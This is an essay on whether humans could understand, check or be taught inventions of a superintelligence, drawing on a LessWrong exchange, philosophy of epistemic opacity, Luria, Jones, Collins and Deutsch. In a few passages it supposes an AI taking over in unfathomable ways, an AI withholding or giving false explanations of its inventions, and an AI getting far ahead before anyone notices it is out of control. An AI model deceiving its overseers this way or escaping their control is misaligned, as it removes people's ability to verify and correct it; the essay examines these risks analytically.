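# Could humans understand technology invented by a superintelligence?

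## What does it mean to understand a technology?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, notes that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess. None of these is a superintelligence, because each excels only in a narrow domain. Some writers reserve the word for a system more capable than large organisations of people. Such a system might produce machines, medicines and mathematical proofs that no person would have found, and people would then have to decide whether to build the machines, take the medicines or believe the proofs. It is disputed whether people could also understand what it produced. Slate's *Explain It to Me Again, Computer* (2013) raised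 the question for general readers under the line "What if technology makes scientific discoveries that we can't understand?"

In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, on the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong, David Manheim asked whether "heights of creation inaccessible to human minds" are a coherent idea. He noted that people watching AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far above human level, can still see roughly what it is doing because it is still playing chess. He was less sure about music, since a superintelligence might compose something that sounds like static to people, who would have no way to tell genius from gibberish. He asked because, if such heights exist, an AI might take over in ways that nobody could fathom. If they do not, he thought people were far more likely to lose power than to die in an instant.

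In a reply collected in *All of samuelshadrach's Comments + Replies*, samuelshadrach argues that an invention can come as a great surprise and still be understandable afterwards. A teacher could perhaps explain a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century, though the explanation would not help sixteenth-century Britain in a war against today's United States. Samuelshadrach thinks people could probably also understand an anti-ageing cure or a von Neumann probe "if someone taught us". A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that would travel to another star system and build copies of itself from the material there.

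Manheim answered that this assumes the conclusion. It holds if the probe or the cure is a type people can already imagine. A superintelligence's version might look more like a "random set of actions" that happens to produce the result than like an engineered system whose parts have purposes. The exchange probably dates from the first half of 2025, since Manheim opened the page on 16 January and the forum's list of samuelshadrach's comments seems to place the replies before an entry about a conversation of 9 May.

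samuelshadrach and Manheim disagree less than they seem to. samuelshadrach agreed that technology beyond human comprehension is possible, and claimed only that humans could comprehend a lot of radically powerful technology, perhaps 500 years' worth of progress. Manheim withdrew the music example because people can already make puzzles that nobody can solve. He asked instead whether important fields have solutions that a superintelligence could understand robustly and humans could not. Their remaining disagreement depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

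### Five grades of grasp

Understanding a technology can mean many things. One is being able to *use* it. A small child can use a refrigerator by putting food inside, setting the dial and shutting the door.

To *check* a technology is to confirm that it works. Someone can check a fridge by leaving a thermometer on the middle shelf for a week and seeing that it stays near 4 °C. They don't need to know what happens behind the panel, and the same approach works for much stranger things. Gwern, an anonymous writer on AI who took part in the LessWrong thread, suggested checking Manheim's static by seeing whether other algorithms can predict or compress it, which they could not do with pure noise. Gwern also gave an existing example. Neural networks that classify images rely partly on patterns that people cannot see, called non-robust features, and researchers can show that these patterns are real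 by erasing them and watching the networks' performance drop. A check covers only what it measures, though. A week of thermometer readings is little evidence of how well the fridge will work in its tenth year, and Manheim raised the same worry about ageing therapies, whose harms might take years to appear.

*Following* the refrigerator means knowing how it works. It moves heat out of the cabinet by boiling a fluid in one place and condensing it in another. Many household models use isobutane, which boils at about −12 °C at atmospheric pressure. The pressure is low in the pipes around the cabinet, so the liquid boils, drawing heat from the food. A compressor then sucks in the vapour and squeezes it to about five times atmospheric pressure, at which isobutane condenses at a little under 40 °C. The kitchen is cooler than that, so the vapour loses heat to the room through the coil at the back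 and condenses. A narrow tube lets the liquid back into the low-pressure side, where it boils again.

An account like this has to stop somewhere. It takes the boiling points as given, and a person can understand how the refrigerator works without knowing why isobutane boils at the temperature it does. Slate's article describes a similar range in science, from simple empirical laws, such as the curve that relates a metal's conductivity to its temperature, to theories like quantum mechanics that describe a mechanism behind what people observe. So "nobody knows how it works" can mean that nobody has any account, or only that the account relies on a measured curve without a mechanism to explain it.

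Someone can *rework* a refrigerator if they can change it and predict its failures. Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace R-134a, a common non-flammable refrigerant, with isobutane. An engineer who can rework refrigerators can say beforehand that the compressor must pump a larger volume of vapour for the same cooling, and that the designer must keep sparks away from any leak because isobutane is flammable. The engineer also knows that dust on the rear coil will raise the electricity bill, and that a slow leak will make the motor run almost constantly.

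To *discover* the refrigerator is to find it without help, as the engineer Jacob Perkins and a few predecessors had to do before he patented a machine of this kind in the 1830s. The search space is the set of all candidate solutions to a problem. The search cost is the number of candidates someone must try, or the amount of computation they must use, before finding one that works. If a design has ten features with ten options each, the search space holds ten billion designs, and an eleventh feature makes it a hundred billion. Instead of trying them all, inventors use heuristics, which are rules or learned judgements about which candidates are worth trying, though these don't guarantee success. One heuristic is "Start with liquids that boil somewhat below the freezing point of water", which rules out most chemicals. samuelshadrach described scientific discovery as a search through an exponential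 space in which every major step needs a good heuristic or model.

The grades are roughly in order of difficulty, but people skip some. A repairer with thirty years' experience may fix refrigerators but give a muddled account of the refrigeration cycle, while a student who can draw the cycle from memory may be unable to fix a broken refrigerator. It also matters whether the person has been taught. In the LessWrong exchange, samuelshadrach claimed that people could follow the probe and the cure after being taught, but nobody claimed that people could discover them. Manheim's "random set of actions" describes something that people could use, and perhaps check, but could not follow even after being taught.

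### One person and many

When we say that we understand a technology, "we" is as vague as "understand". No single person understands everything in a modern refrigerator. A chemist knows the refrigerant, a mechanical engineer the compressor, and someone else the control electronics, and each only uses or checks what the others supply. It still seems right to say that people understand refrigerators, because these specialists have the knowledge between them and can consult one another.

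A community follows a technology in this sense only if somebody follows each part and somebody follows how the parts affect each other. The second condition is easy to overlook. When manufacturers replaced the refrigerant R-12 with R-134a, they could not keep using the same mineral oil to lubricate the compressor, because R-134a does not mix with it. Oil that escapes into the pipes tends to stay there, and the compressor wears out. A chemist who knew only the refrigerant and a mechanic who knew only the compressor could each have been right about their own part and still ruined the machine.

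R-12 also shows that a community can lack a kind of expert it needs without noticing. Refrigeration engineers had worked with R-12 for some forty years when two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in 1974 that gases of its family could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The engineers understood their machine well enough, but predicting this harm took a kind of specialist they had no reason to employ.

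A cure for ageing might be understood the same way, with thousands of specialists each following a piece of it. The research community would then understand the cure, although patients and most doctors could only use it. To assess a claim that "humans" could or could not understand an invention, we therefore need to know whether it refers to a person or a profession.

### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers of science have a term for the condition in which people can use a process without following it. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), who wrote about computer simulation, called it epistemic opacity. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, separates two notions in his work. In paraphrase:

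- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result deserves belief.
- A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if the person's own nature makes it impossible to know all of them.

San Pedro García calls the ordinary kind of opacity "weak". A weather simulation is a fair example, because it does far more arithmetic than a forecaster could read. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes opacity as an inability, either practical or in principle, to survey or verify the steps from input to output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, also counts a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time. By that definition, a drug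 whose action would take ten years to trace is opaque to a health minister who has to approve or refuse it this month.

Both definitions are relative to a knower, so a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Gwern gave the example of a chess player who might move the pieces about on a computer until a buffer overflow gives them the win. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The moves would look random to a grandmaster, but a programmer who knew how the software used its memory could explain every one. Essential opacity also depends on the nature of the knower, so a process that no human could survey might be plain to a mind with a larger memory. Human minds are often opaque to each other in this sense too, and partly to themselves, as *In the Next Great Transformation AI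 will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes.

Only Humphreys's weak definition of opacity refers to time. Someone who does not know the relevant elements today may learn them by next year, so teaching can end weak opacity but not essential opacity. The same distinction applies to the LessWrong exchange, where samuelshadrach expected a superintelligence's inventions to be mostly weakly opaque to people, while Manheim thought some might be essentially opaque. The physicist David Deutsch would disagree with Manheim, since he holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained.

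Humphreys's definitions have critics. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, says philosophers usually trace opacity to a person's limitations, such as a lack of technical skill, and argues that some cases in simulation and machine learning have other causes. He may well be right about the causes, but opacity is still relative to whoever is trying to survey the process, even when the process's own structure makes that hard. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the original definition too narrow but grants that simulations are opaque partly because they include too many computations.

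The word "all" is also a problem. Taken strictly, it makes a refrigerator opaque to an engineer who doesn't know which alloy is in the compressor's valves, and it makes almost every technology opaque to almost everyone. San Pedro García proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, which describes the refrigerator case much better.

### Four sources of opacity

An invention can be opaque to people for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

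1. Missing background. The invention rests on ideas that the learner has never met. samuelshadrach pictured a visitor from the sixteenth century who spends a day at a nuclear facility and leaves with no notion of what it does. The visitor would need textbooks that take the concepts one at a time.
2. Length. Each step is within the learner's power, but there are too many of them to get through, as in the simulations that Beisbart describes.
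3. No short explanation. A long argument often has a central idea that a teacher can state in a page. Some results may have no such idea behind them. Gwern's candidate was the endgame tablebase, a computed database of perfect moves for chess positions with few pieces, whose longest wins he regarded as brute facts about the game.
4. An unwilling teacher. A short and clear explanation exists, and the AI withholds it, gives a false one or does not try. samuelshadrach noted that the AI "has to want to explain" its inventions in simple terms. Willingness would not be enough without skill, and the same commenter wondered whether chess endgames seem inscrutable only because no AI yet grasps human readers well enough to write a good textbook about them.

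## Could people in 1500 have been taught the technology of 2000?

History provides more evidence about missing background knowledge than about the other reasons people might not understand a technology, because centuries of invention have already produced things that earlier people could not have imagined. If someone from 1500 could have learned how the technology of 2000 works, then a large gap in knowledge does not by itself put an invention beyond human understanding.

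### The air conditioner

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks what people in the eleventh century would have made of an air conditioner. They knew houses get hot and could have thought of sensible remedies, such as running cool river water over nearby surfaces. But if they had been shown only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would not have recognized it as a good idea.

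A perfect blueprint of an air conditioner would not have helped a builder in 1500 much. It would show a closed loop of tubing with a pump in it, partly inside the house and partly outside, and nothing cold going in. An intelligent builder might well predict that the machine would heat the house, since moving parts get warm when they rub. (An air conditioner standing entirely inside a sealed room does heat it.) The builder would not know how pressure changes the temperature at which a fluid boils and condenses, or that electricity can drive the pump. With those facts, the blueprint would make sense. A teacher could start with evaporation, because people in hot countries had long known that water in a porous jar stays cool as some of it seeps out and evaporates.

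Yudkowsky uses the example to explain two conditions:

- An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in some domain, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do. This is the weak form.
- An agent is *strongly* cognitively uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't, and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as likely to succeed.

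The weak form of uncontainability is common. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the chessboard, though the novice can be sure that it won't knock the board over. No player is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can force a draw against a perfect player. An agent also doesn't have to be smarter than we are to be uncontainable. Yudkowsky notes that a fairly unintelligent program can surprise people if it searches a part of the search space that they handle badly.

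The air conditioner illustrates the strong form, which is defined by what observers can judge "in advance", before anyone explains anything to them. They might still understand the strategy completely an hour later. It is a separate question whether anything would stay incomprehensible to people after any amount of teaching, as an air conditioner presumably does to a chimpanzee.

No earlier generation knew every physical law that matters for technology, and ours probably doesn't either, so a superintelligence could probably produce some blueprints that people today would not recognise as good. This is less likely in fields that scientists understand well. For example, chemists know enough about reactions to be confident that no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person or machine mixing them.

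### A bomb for the sixteenth century

The date mattered when samuelshadrach imagined explaining a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century, because people then had guns but not Newton's physics.

People in 1500 knew about guns, which would help a teacher explain one kind of nuclear bomb. In the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima, a charge fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. The teacher could then say that the metal consists of tiny particles, and that some of these split when a much smaller particle hits them. Each split gives off heat and two or three more of the smaller particles. In a small lump, most of these escape. In a big enough lump, about two of them split others, so the number of splits keeps doubling. The story about grains of wheat that double on each square of a chessboard was already centuries old, so some listeners would know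 how quickly doubling produces huge numbers. Starting from one atom, eighty doublings split about a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second.

A listener who had understood that would follow in outline how the bomb works. They would be taking the particles on trust, as most people do now, and could not say how much uranium the bomb needs or how to separate the sort that splits easily from the rest. They would need textbooks to learn these things. A day's visit to a nuclear power station would be a poor substitute, because a visitor would see hot water, steam and turning wheels, and might reasonably conclude that the heat came from a furnace somewhere, a mistake that more looking would not correct.

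### Illiteracy and schooling

Another commenter found this far too optimistic, writing that the average person in 1600 was illiterate and superstitious and could perhaps add and subtract single digits. The commenter asked, "You're going to explain nuclear physics?" samuelshadrach replied that someone could test this today by finding an illiterate and superstitious person, ideally from an isolated community, and paying for their education up to university level.

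I know of no experiment that tests this directly, but in the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria compared people in Uzbekistan who had some schooling with people who had none. Glozman writes in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia* that Luria designed the study with his colleague Lev Vygotsky. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes participants ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to active workers on collective farms and women taking short courses for kindergarten teachers. None had any higher education.

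One task was to repeat a syllogism, a short argument in which two statements lead to a conclusion. Rozenberg Quarterly reports that people with schooling saw how the parts fitted together and repeated them easily, while people without schooling heard unconnected statements. In one syllogism, the two statements were that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, and the question was whether gold rusts. An unschooled participant repeated it as "Precious metals rust. Precious gold rusts", followed by two questions.

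Luria's findings suggest that a sixteenth-century student might struggle with physics, which requires combining many more than two premises. But his schooled participants came from the same region as the unschooled ones and had not had much schooling, so the gap between the groups was associated with a fairly modest amount of teaching.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the teaching caused. Cole (1976), in the *Foreword* to Luria's book, notes that the Soviet campaign to collectivise farming was at its height at the time, so the people with more schooling had often changed their work and way of life as well. Luria and Vygotsky were also not neutral, because they believed that modernisation would lead directly to a revolution in how people think (Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues, 2021). A villager who garbles a syllogism may reason well about crops and prices but never have met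 a stranger who asks this kind of question.

There is better evidence that schooling itself raises intelligence test scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. Some of the studies compared people with different amounts of education, adjusting for their scores on earlier intelligence tests. Others used changes in the law that made some pupils stay at school longer, or compared children whose birthdays fell just either side of the cut-off for starting school. An extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, and the gain lasted across the life span.

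The estimates mostly concern one more year of school for people who already had several, so multiplying them by twelve wouldn't reliably predict how much a Tudor farmhand's IQ would rise after twelve years of school. A higher IQ score also doesn't imply knowledge of physics. But the estimates do suggest that the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems depends partly on teaching. The objection leaves this out by treating the average person's ability in 1600 as fixed.

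A population in 1500 could probably have been taught the technology of 2000 over a generation. Most nuclear engineers alive in 2000 had ancestors in 1500 who could not read. Inherited ability doesn't change much in twenty generations or so, so a baby from 1500, raised and schooled in 2000, would presumably have had about the usual chance of becoming an engineer. A forty-year-old from 1500 would have found it much harder, and an average adult probably could not have understood the bomb from an afternoon's explanation.

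### The burden of knowledge

A generation is a long time to wait for an explanation, and the amount to learn keeps growing. In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), the economist Benjamin Jones collected the ages at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their famous work. The average rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Some of that rise might only reflect an aging population, so Jones fitted a model to separate this effect from that of having more to learn. He estimated that great innovators began producing major ideas at about 23 at the start of the century and about 31 at the end, and found no increase in their output after middle age to make up for the late start. Athletes, whose sports do not take longer to learn with each generation, broke records and won awards at much the same ages throughout the century.

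Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, found similar trends among less famous inventors, using 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technical categories. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. I would put less weight on the ages, because Jones got them by matching names and postcodes against a public website of birthdays. He found only about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors, and warns that they were not a random sample.

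He found that inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29, even though drugs presumably take more learning than amusement devices. But team sizes differed, averaging 2.91 people for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices.

Jones accounts for this with a model in which the knowledge behind a technology lies around a circle. If *D* is the depth of that knowledge and *b* is the share of the circle that an inventor masters, the inventor's education takes (*bD*)^ε of effort, where ε is positive. People move into whichever fields pay best until incomes even out, and at that point they are willing to put the same effort into education in every field, so *bD* is the same in every field. If a field has twice as much to know, each inventor masters half as much of the circle, and covering all of it takes twice as many people. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff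 had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

Discovering something usually takes more knowledge than understanding it, so these inventors' ages overstate how long a student would need to study existing technology. Still, if the typical age at first patent kept rising by 0.66 years a decade, it would go from 29 to 62 over five more centuries. This extrapolates a short run of data across 500 years, so it isn't a reliable forecast, but people clearly could not keep lengthening their studies indefinitely. They would have to specialize more narrowly, and then a profession might understand a technology that none of its members understood alone.

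samuelshadrach raised a further difficulty, which is that progress may accelerate. The society of 2000 is explainable to that of 1500, on this view, but 2500 may be much further from 2000 than 2000 was from 1500. Calendar years are a poor measure of what a student has to learn. Jones's work gives some reason to doubt that acceleration is automatic, because productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century even though far more people were doing research. He suggests that the burden of knowledge is part of the reason, since every researcher is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate.

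An AI need not share that limit, because its developers can copy what one system has learned into another in minutes. If a superintelligence made 500 years of progress in ten years, every piece of it might be teachable, but a generation of specialists would not have time to grow up and learn it.

### What the textbooks leave out

Textbooks have another weakness, which matters more for building a machine than for understanding how it works. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

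In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked with one, and a single visit was often not enough.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes one detail that the readers missed. The circuit diagram showed a wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy. The wire was then so long that its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laser saw a metal frame that held the capacitor up next to the electrode, so they built one too.

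The builders of the working lasers could not always have supplied such details, because they did not know which ones mattered. One developer told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, which contradicted each other. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found the electrodes impossible to make, but a second filed them roughly to shape and a third used aluminium banister rail, and both their lasers worked perfectly well.

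Philosophers and sociologists call this know-how *tacit knowledge*, a term from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Collins argues that every kind of knowledge includes some tacit knowledge, and that some of it may be impossible in principle to put into words.

The failures in the laser study show that the published articles were inadequate, but not that no article could have been adequate. Some of the early articles left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also accepted that someone might yet build the laser from publications alone. More detailed instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers, did appear later, and the first thing one American laboratory did with them was telephone the authors to ask whether the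 tolerances were right.

Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. He attributes the delay partly to their lack of tacit knowledge.

These were trained physicists copying their contemporaries. A scholar in 1500 with a shelf of modern textbooks would have a much harder time, and might come to understand quite well how a nuclear reactor works and still be unable to weld its pipes properly. A superintelligence could perhaps write better instructions than the Canadians did, if it knew which details mattered and which ones its readers would get wrong.

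### Understanding the weapon and losing the war

samuelshadrach brought up the bomb mainly to make a point about power, which was that explanations would not save sixteenth-century Britain from today's United States.

Suppose the explanations arrived a year before the war. When it began, the best scholars in London might understand how a jet engine works and why a uranium bomb explodes, but their gunners still could not hit a bomber at 12,000 metres. London could not build such weapons itself either, because it would have no electricity supply, precision machine tools or plant for separating uranium, and it could not build those in a year, or probably in fifty.

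An enemy is also unlikely to send the textbooks. Without them, Britain would face an opponent that was strongly uncontainable in Yudkowsky's sense. British commanders would post lookouts for ships, because invaders came by ship, and even if they captured the plan of attack, they might think it was a poor one. They could have understood the plan if someone had explained it, but that would not protect them when the enemy carried it out.

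David Manheim, whose question began the exchange, replied that the comparison assumes an AI that is already an extraordinarily strong superintelligence, since it would have to get 500 years ahead before anyone noticed that it was out of control. I think he is right, so the war illustrates what a 500-year lead would do, not how likely one is. A five-year lead would be quite different, because the weaker side might already have the factories and lack only the design.

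## Is there a limit to what human minds can understand?

A teacher could have given someone from 1500 the knowledge they lacked. But several philosophers think there are things no teacher could get people today to understand, because human brains can form only certain kinds of ideas. If they are right, a superintelligence might build a machine that no human could understand, however patiently the superintelligence explained it. David Deutsch thinks this is impossible because he believes people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained.

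### Universal explainers

Deutsch sets out his view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AIs would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. His answer amounts to this:

1. The brain is a universal computer, which means that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. So the only limits that hardware puts on a brain are speed and memory.
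3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Another mind might have special hardware for some concept. But that hardware would itself be a kind of computer, so people could build a device that did the same job and connect it to their brains.
5. Understanding an explanation is a matter of running the right program.
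6. So people can understand any explanation that another mind can.

Deutsch illustrated the fourth step with love. If somebody were born without the part of the brain needed for love, a device could replace that part by sending the right signals to the rest of the brain. He did not state the fifth step explicitly, but the conclusion depends on it, because the earlier steps are about what brains can compute and the conclusion is about what people can understand. The fifth step also introduces the analogy with computers.

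A person can carry out a computation without understanding what it is about. Suppose a ten-year-old is given instructions for calculating a neural network's output for a chest X-ray. The X-ray is a grid of numbers, and every instruction is something like "multiply these two numbers and add the answer to the total". If the network needs ten million multiplications, and the child does one every ten seconds for eight hours a day, the job takes about nine and a half years. At the end the child writes down a number that means "probably pneumonia", without knowing that any of it had to do with lungs. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing a word of the language.

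Deutsch could answer that the child is running the wrong program and could acquire the one for understanding X-rays at medical school. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on whether people can learn every such program, and the brain's universality doesn't settle this. A laptop is universal too, but it can't play chess until someone installs a chess program.

Deutsch's remarks about apes show the gap in the argument. He told Patel that it is probably possible to give an ape a human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the ape's hardware is nearly good enough. But no ape can learn quantum theory from lessons, so people must have some software that apes lack. The first four steps don't rule out that people would need the same sort of rewiring to understand some of a superintelligence's inventions.

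*The Beginning of Infinity* also has an argument about software. Deutsch points out that a small change can make a limited system universal. Roman numerals run out of symbols for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. He thinks explanation is similar, so that a mind can explain either anything or nothing. Patel suggested a counterexample, a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, which looks like a limited form of creativity. Deutsch replied that inherited programs can deal with new surroundings, as when a wolf runs between trees it has never seen, and that no cat can tell a story.

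He may be right about cats, but a system can be universal for one range of things and not for a wider one. We can write every whole number with the ten digits, but we need another convention to write a half. People have explained a great deal since they began telling stories, but it doesn't follow that the same ability lets them explain everything.

Patel also said that more than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. He thought the difficulty was too common to be a hardware defect, so these people lacked knowledge and a reason to acquire it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn, and to relatives of his who learned new languages quickly once they had to emigrate.

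Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which is hard to explain if ability depends on culture and choice. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some unidentified trait in their children. This answer is weak because he could not say what the trait was, but he didn't really need it. People could inherit differences in speed and memory and still eventually understand the same things, though some would take much longer.

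"Eventually" might be a very long time. Deutsch accepts that people die before they can have every possible conversation, and that some route-planning problems would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. He regards these as limits on resources, not on the kinds of thing people can understand. The distinction is sound in the theory of computation, but it would not much help engineers faced with a machine that takes ten thousand years to understand. Deutsch's remedy is to extend the brain, which Patel doubted would be easy. Until somebody does it, an invention could be impossible for anyone alive to understand, even if Deutsch is right.

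### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people are *cognitively closed* to some truths. In his sense, a type of mind is closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand the theory. A dog, for example, is closed to the theory of electrons.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) rejects McGinn's conclusion but spells out what it requires. The obstacle has to be in the mind. People cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could an alien with a far better brain, so this isn't closure. The obstacle must also hold in principle, so a shortage of time or money doesn't count, and it must put the true theory completely out of reach. By this standard, the machine that takes ten thousand years to understand is not an example of closure.

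*Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that some truths about the world will be unthinkable for any mind, including the human mind. Fodor reasons that a mind must have some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, don't learn, and that this structure limits which beliefs the mind can have.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reaches the same conclusion from studying language. He holds that children learn to speak so easily because their brains come prepared for only a few of the possible grammars. He suggests that people may also have a "science-forming faculty" that prepares them for certain theories and leaves others out of reach. Chomsky therefore distinguishes *problems*, which people can solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. Heredity was a problem, and biologists solved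 it with the help of DNA. He does not think anyone can draw a sharp line between the two.

McGinn is bolder and names some mysteries, including free will, the self and how a brain produces consciousness. He argues that people understand things by breaking them down into simple elements and finding the laws by which these combine, as physicists do with particles and linguists with words. He thinks conscious states do not break down into parts of the brain in this way. Vlerick doubts that all human understanding works this way, and gives epidemiology and climate science as likely exceptions.

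McGinn's argument is rather encouraging about technology. A refrigerator is a set of parts that affect one another in lawlike ways, and so is nearly everything else that engineers build. If people think the way McGinn says they do, they should be best at understanding machines. His pessimism might apply to a device whose purpose was to produce conscious experience. People could perhaps build one from instructions and confirm that it did something, but still be unable to understand why it produced any experience.

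The astronomer Martin Rees argues more simply that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, so perhaps there are aspects of reality that human brains cannot understand either. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* defends Rees by arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. According to the same article, Deutsch thinks accepting Rees's view is like going back to explaining nature by the whims of gods.

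Both points are weak. Human brains didn't evolve to understand black holes, but physicists worked out that such things could exist decades before astronomers found one. What brains evolved for is therefore a poor guide to what they can do. People invoked gods to explain storms and diseases, whereas Rees isn't trying to explain anything by saying that it may be beyond us.

One weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that their trouble with physics may come mostly from having no language, which people do have. A chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, but it also cannot read, ask what a word means or write anything down. To be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, an alien or an AI might need some further ability that matters as much as language does. Nobody has described such an ability, but that doesn't rule it out, since a chimpanzee could not have described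 language.

### Paper, instruments and colleagues

Vlerick accepts that human minds have a built-in structure that limits what they can think, but he denies that this makes any part of the world unknowable. He finds two confusions in the arguments of Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn.

One distinction Vlerick draws is between a description and the thing described. Aliens might have theories in a form that no human could think in, but people might be able to describe the same facts in another way. Someone who doesn't understand the equation *x*² + *y*² = 1 can still learn what a circle is by drawing one with a compass. Likewise, an AI's internal description of a machine might be useless to people even though they could understand a different description. Vlerick doesn't claim that a usable description always exists, only that we can't infer closure from the fact that minds have limits.

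The other confusion is between what a mind can do alone and what it can do with help. Few people can multiply 4,827 by 6,394 in their heads, but many schoolchildren can do it on paper. Notation can also express an idea more compactly. James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 as twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside later found a notation that reduced its core to four. Microscopes and telescopes let people see things they couldn't see with their eyes alone, and colleagues can each master part of a subject too big for one person.

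Vlerick and Boudry add that "understanding" can mean having a true theory or having an intuitive grasp of a theory, and that people can have either without the other. A historian may fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, although it wrongly has the Sun and planets circling the Earth. A community might also have a true theory that none of its members finds intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is mostly that certain questions bewilder people, which shows a lack of intuitive grasp but doesn't show that the true theory is out of reach.

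Quantum mechanics may be an example of something human minds can't fully understand. The Scientific American article presents it as a sign that physics is reaching the limits of human thought, since most physicists accept it because it works, not because it makes sense to them. But they can use it to design a laser and predict how a different material would change the colour of the beam, so they can *rework* the laser. If a superintelligence's inventions bewildered engineers the way quantum mechanics bewilders physicists, the engineers would still be far better off than people who only knew which button to press.

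Paper and colleagues can only help so much. Paper can store a long explanation, but a reader still has to connect its pages. If each page made sense only to someone who had most of the other pages in mind, taking notes would help much less than it does with multiplication. A team has the same difficulty, because somebody must still connect the parts. A good notation, if one exists, might solve the problem, as it did for Maxwell's equations.

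The answer also depends on what counts as help. If the helper can be the superintelligence itself, then a person and the AI together trivially "understand" everything the AI does. A better test is whether the person could notice a mistake. For example, someone who knows long multiplication can find the column where a calculation went wrong, which someone who copies the answer from a calculator can't do.

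### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims to show that limits of this kind are unavoidable. He makes two claims about advanced AI:

- *Unexplainability*: for some of its decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
- *Incomprehensibility*: for some of its decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

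He illustrates the first with a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. If the network reports all hundred facts and all its weights, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight also contributed.

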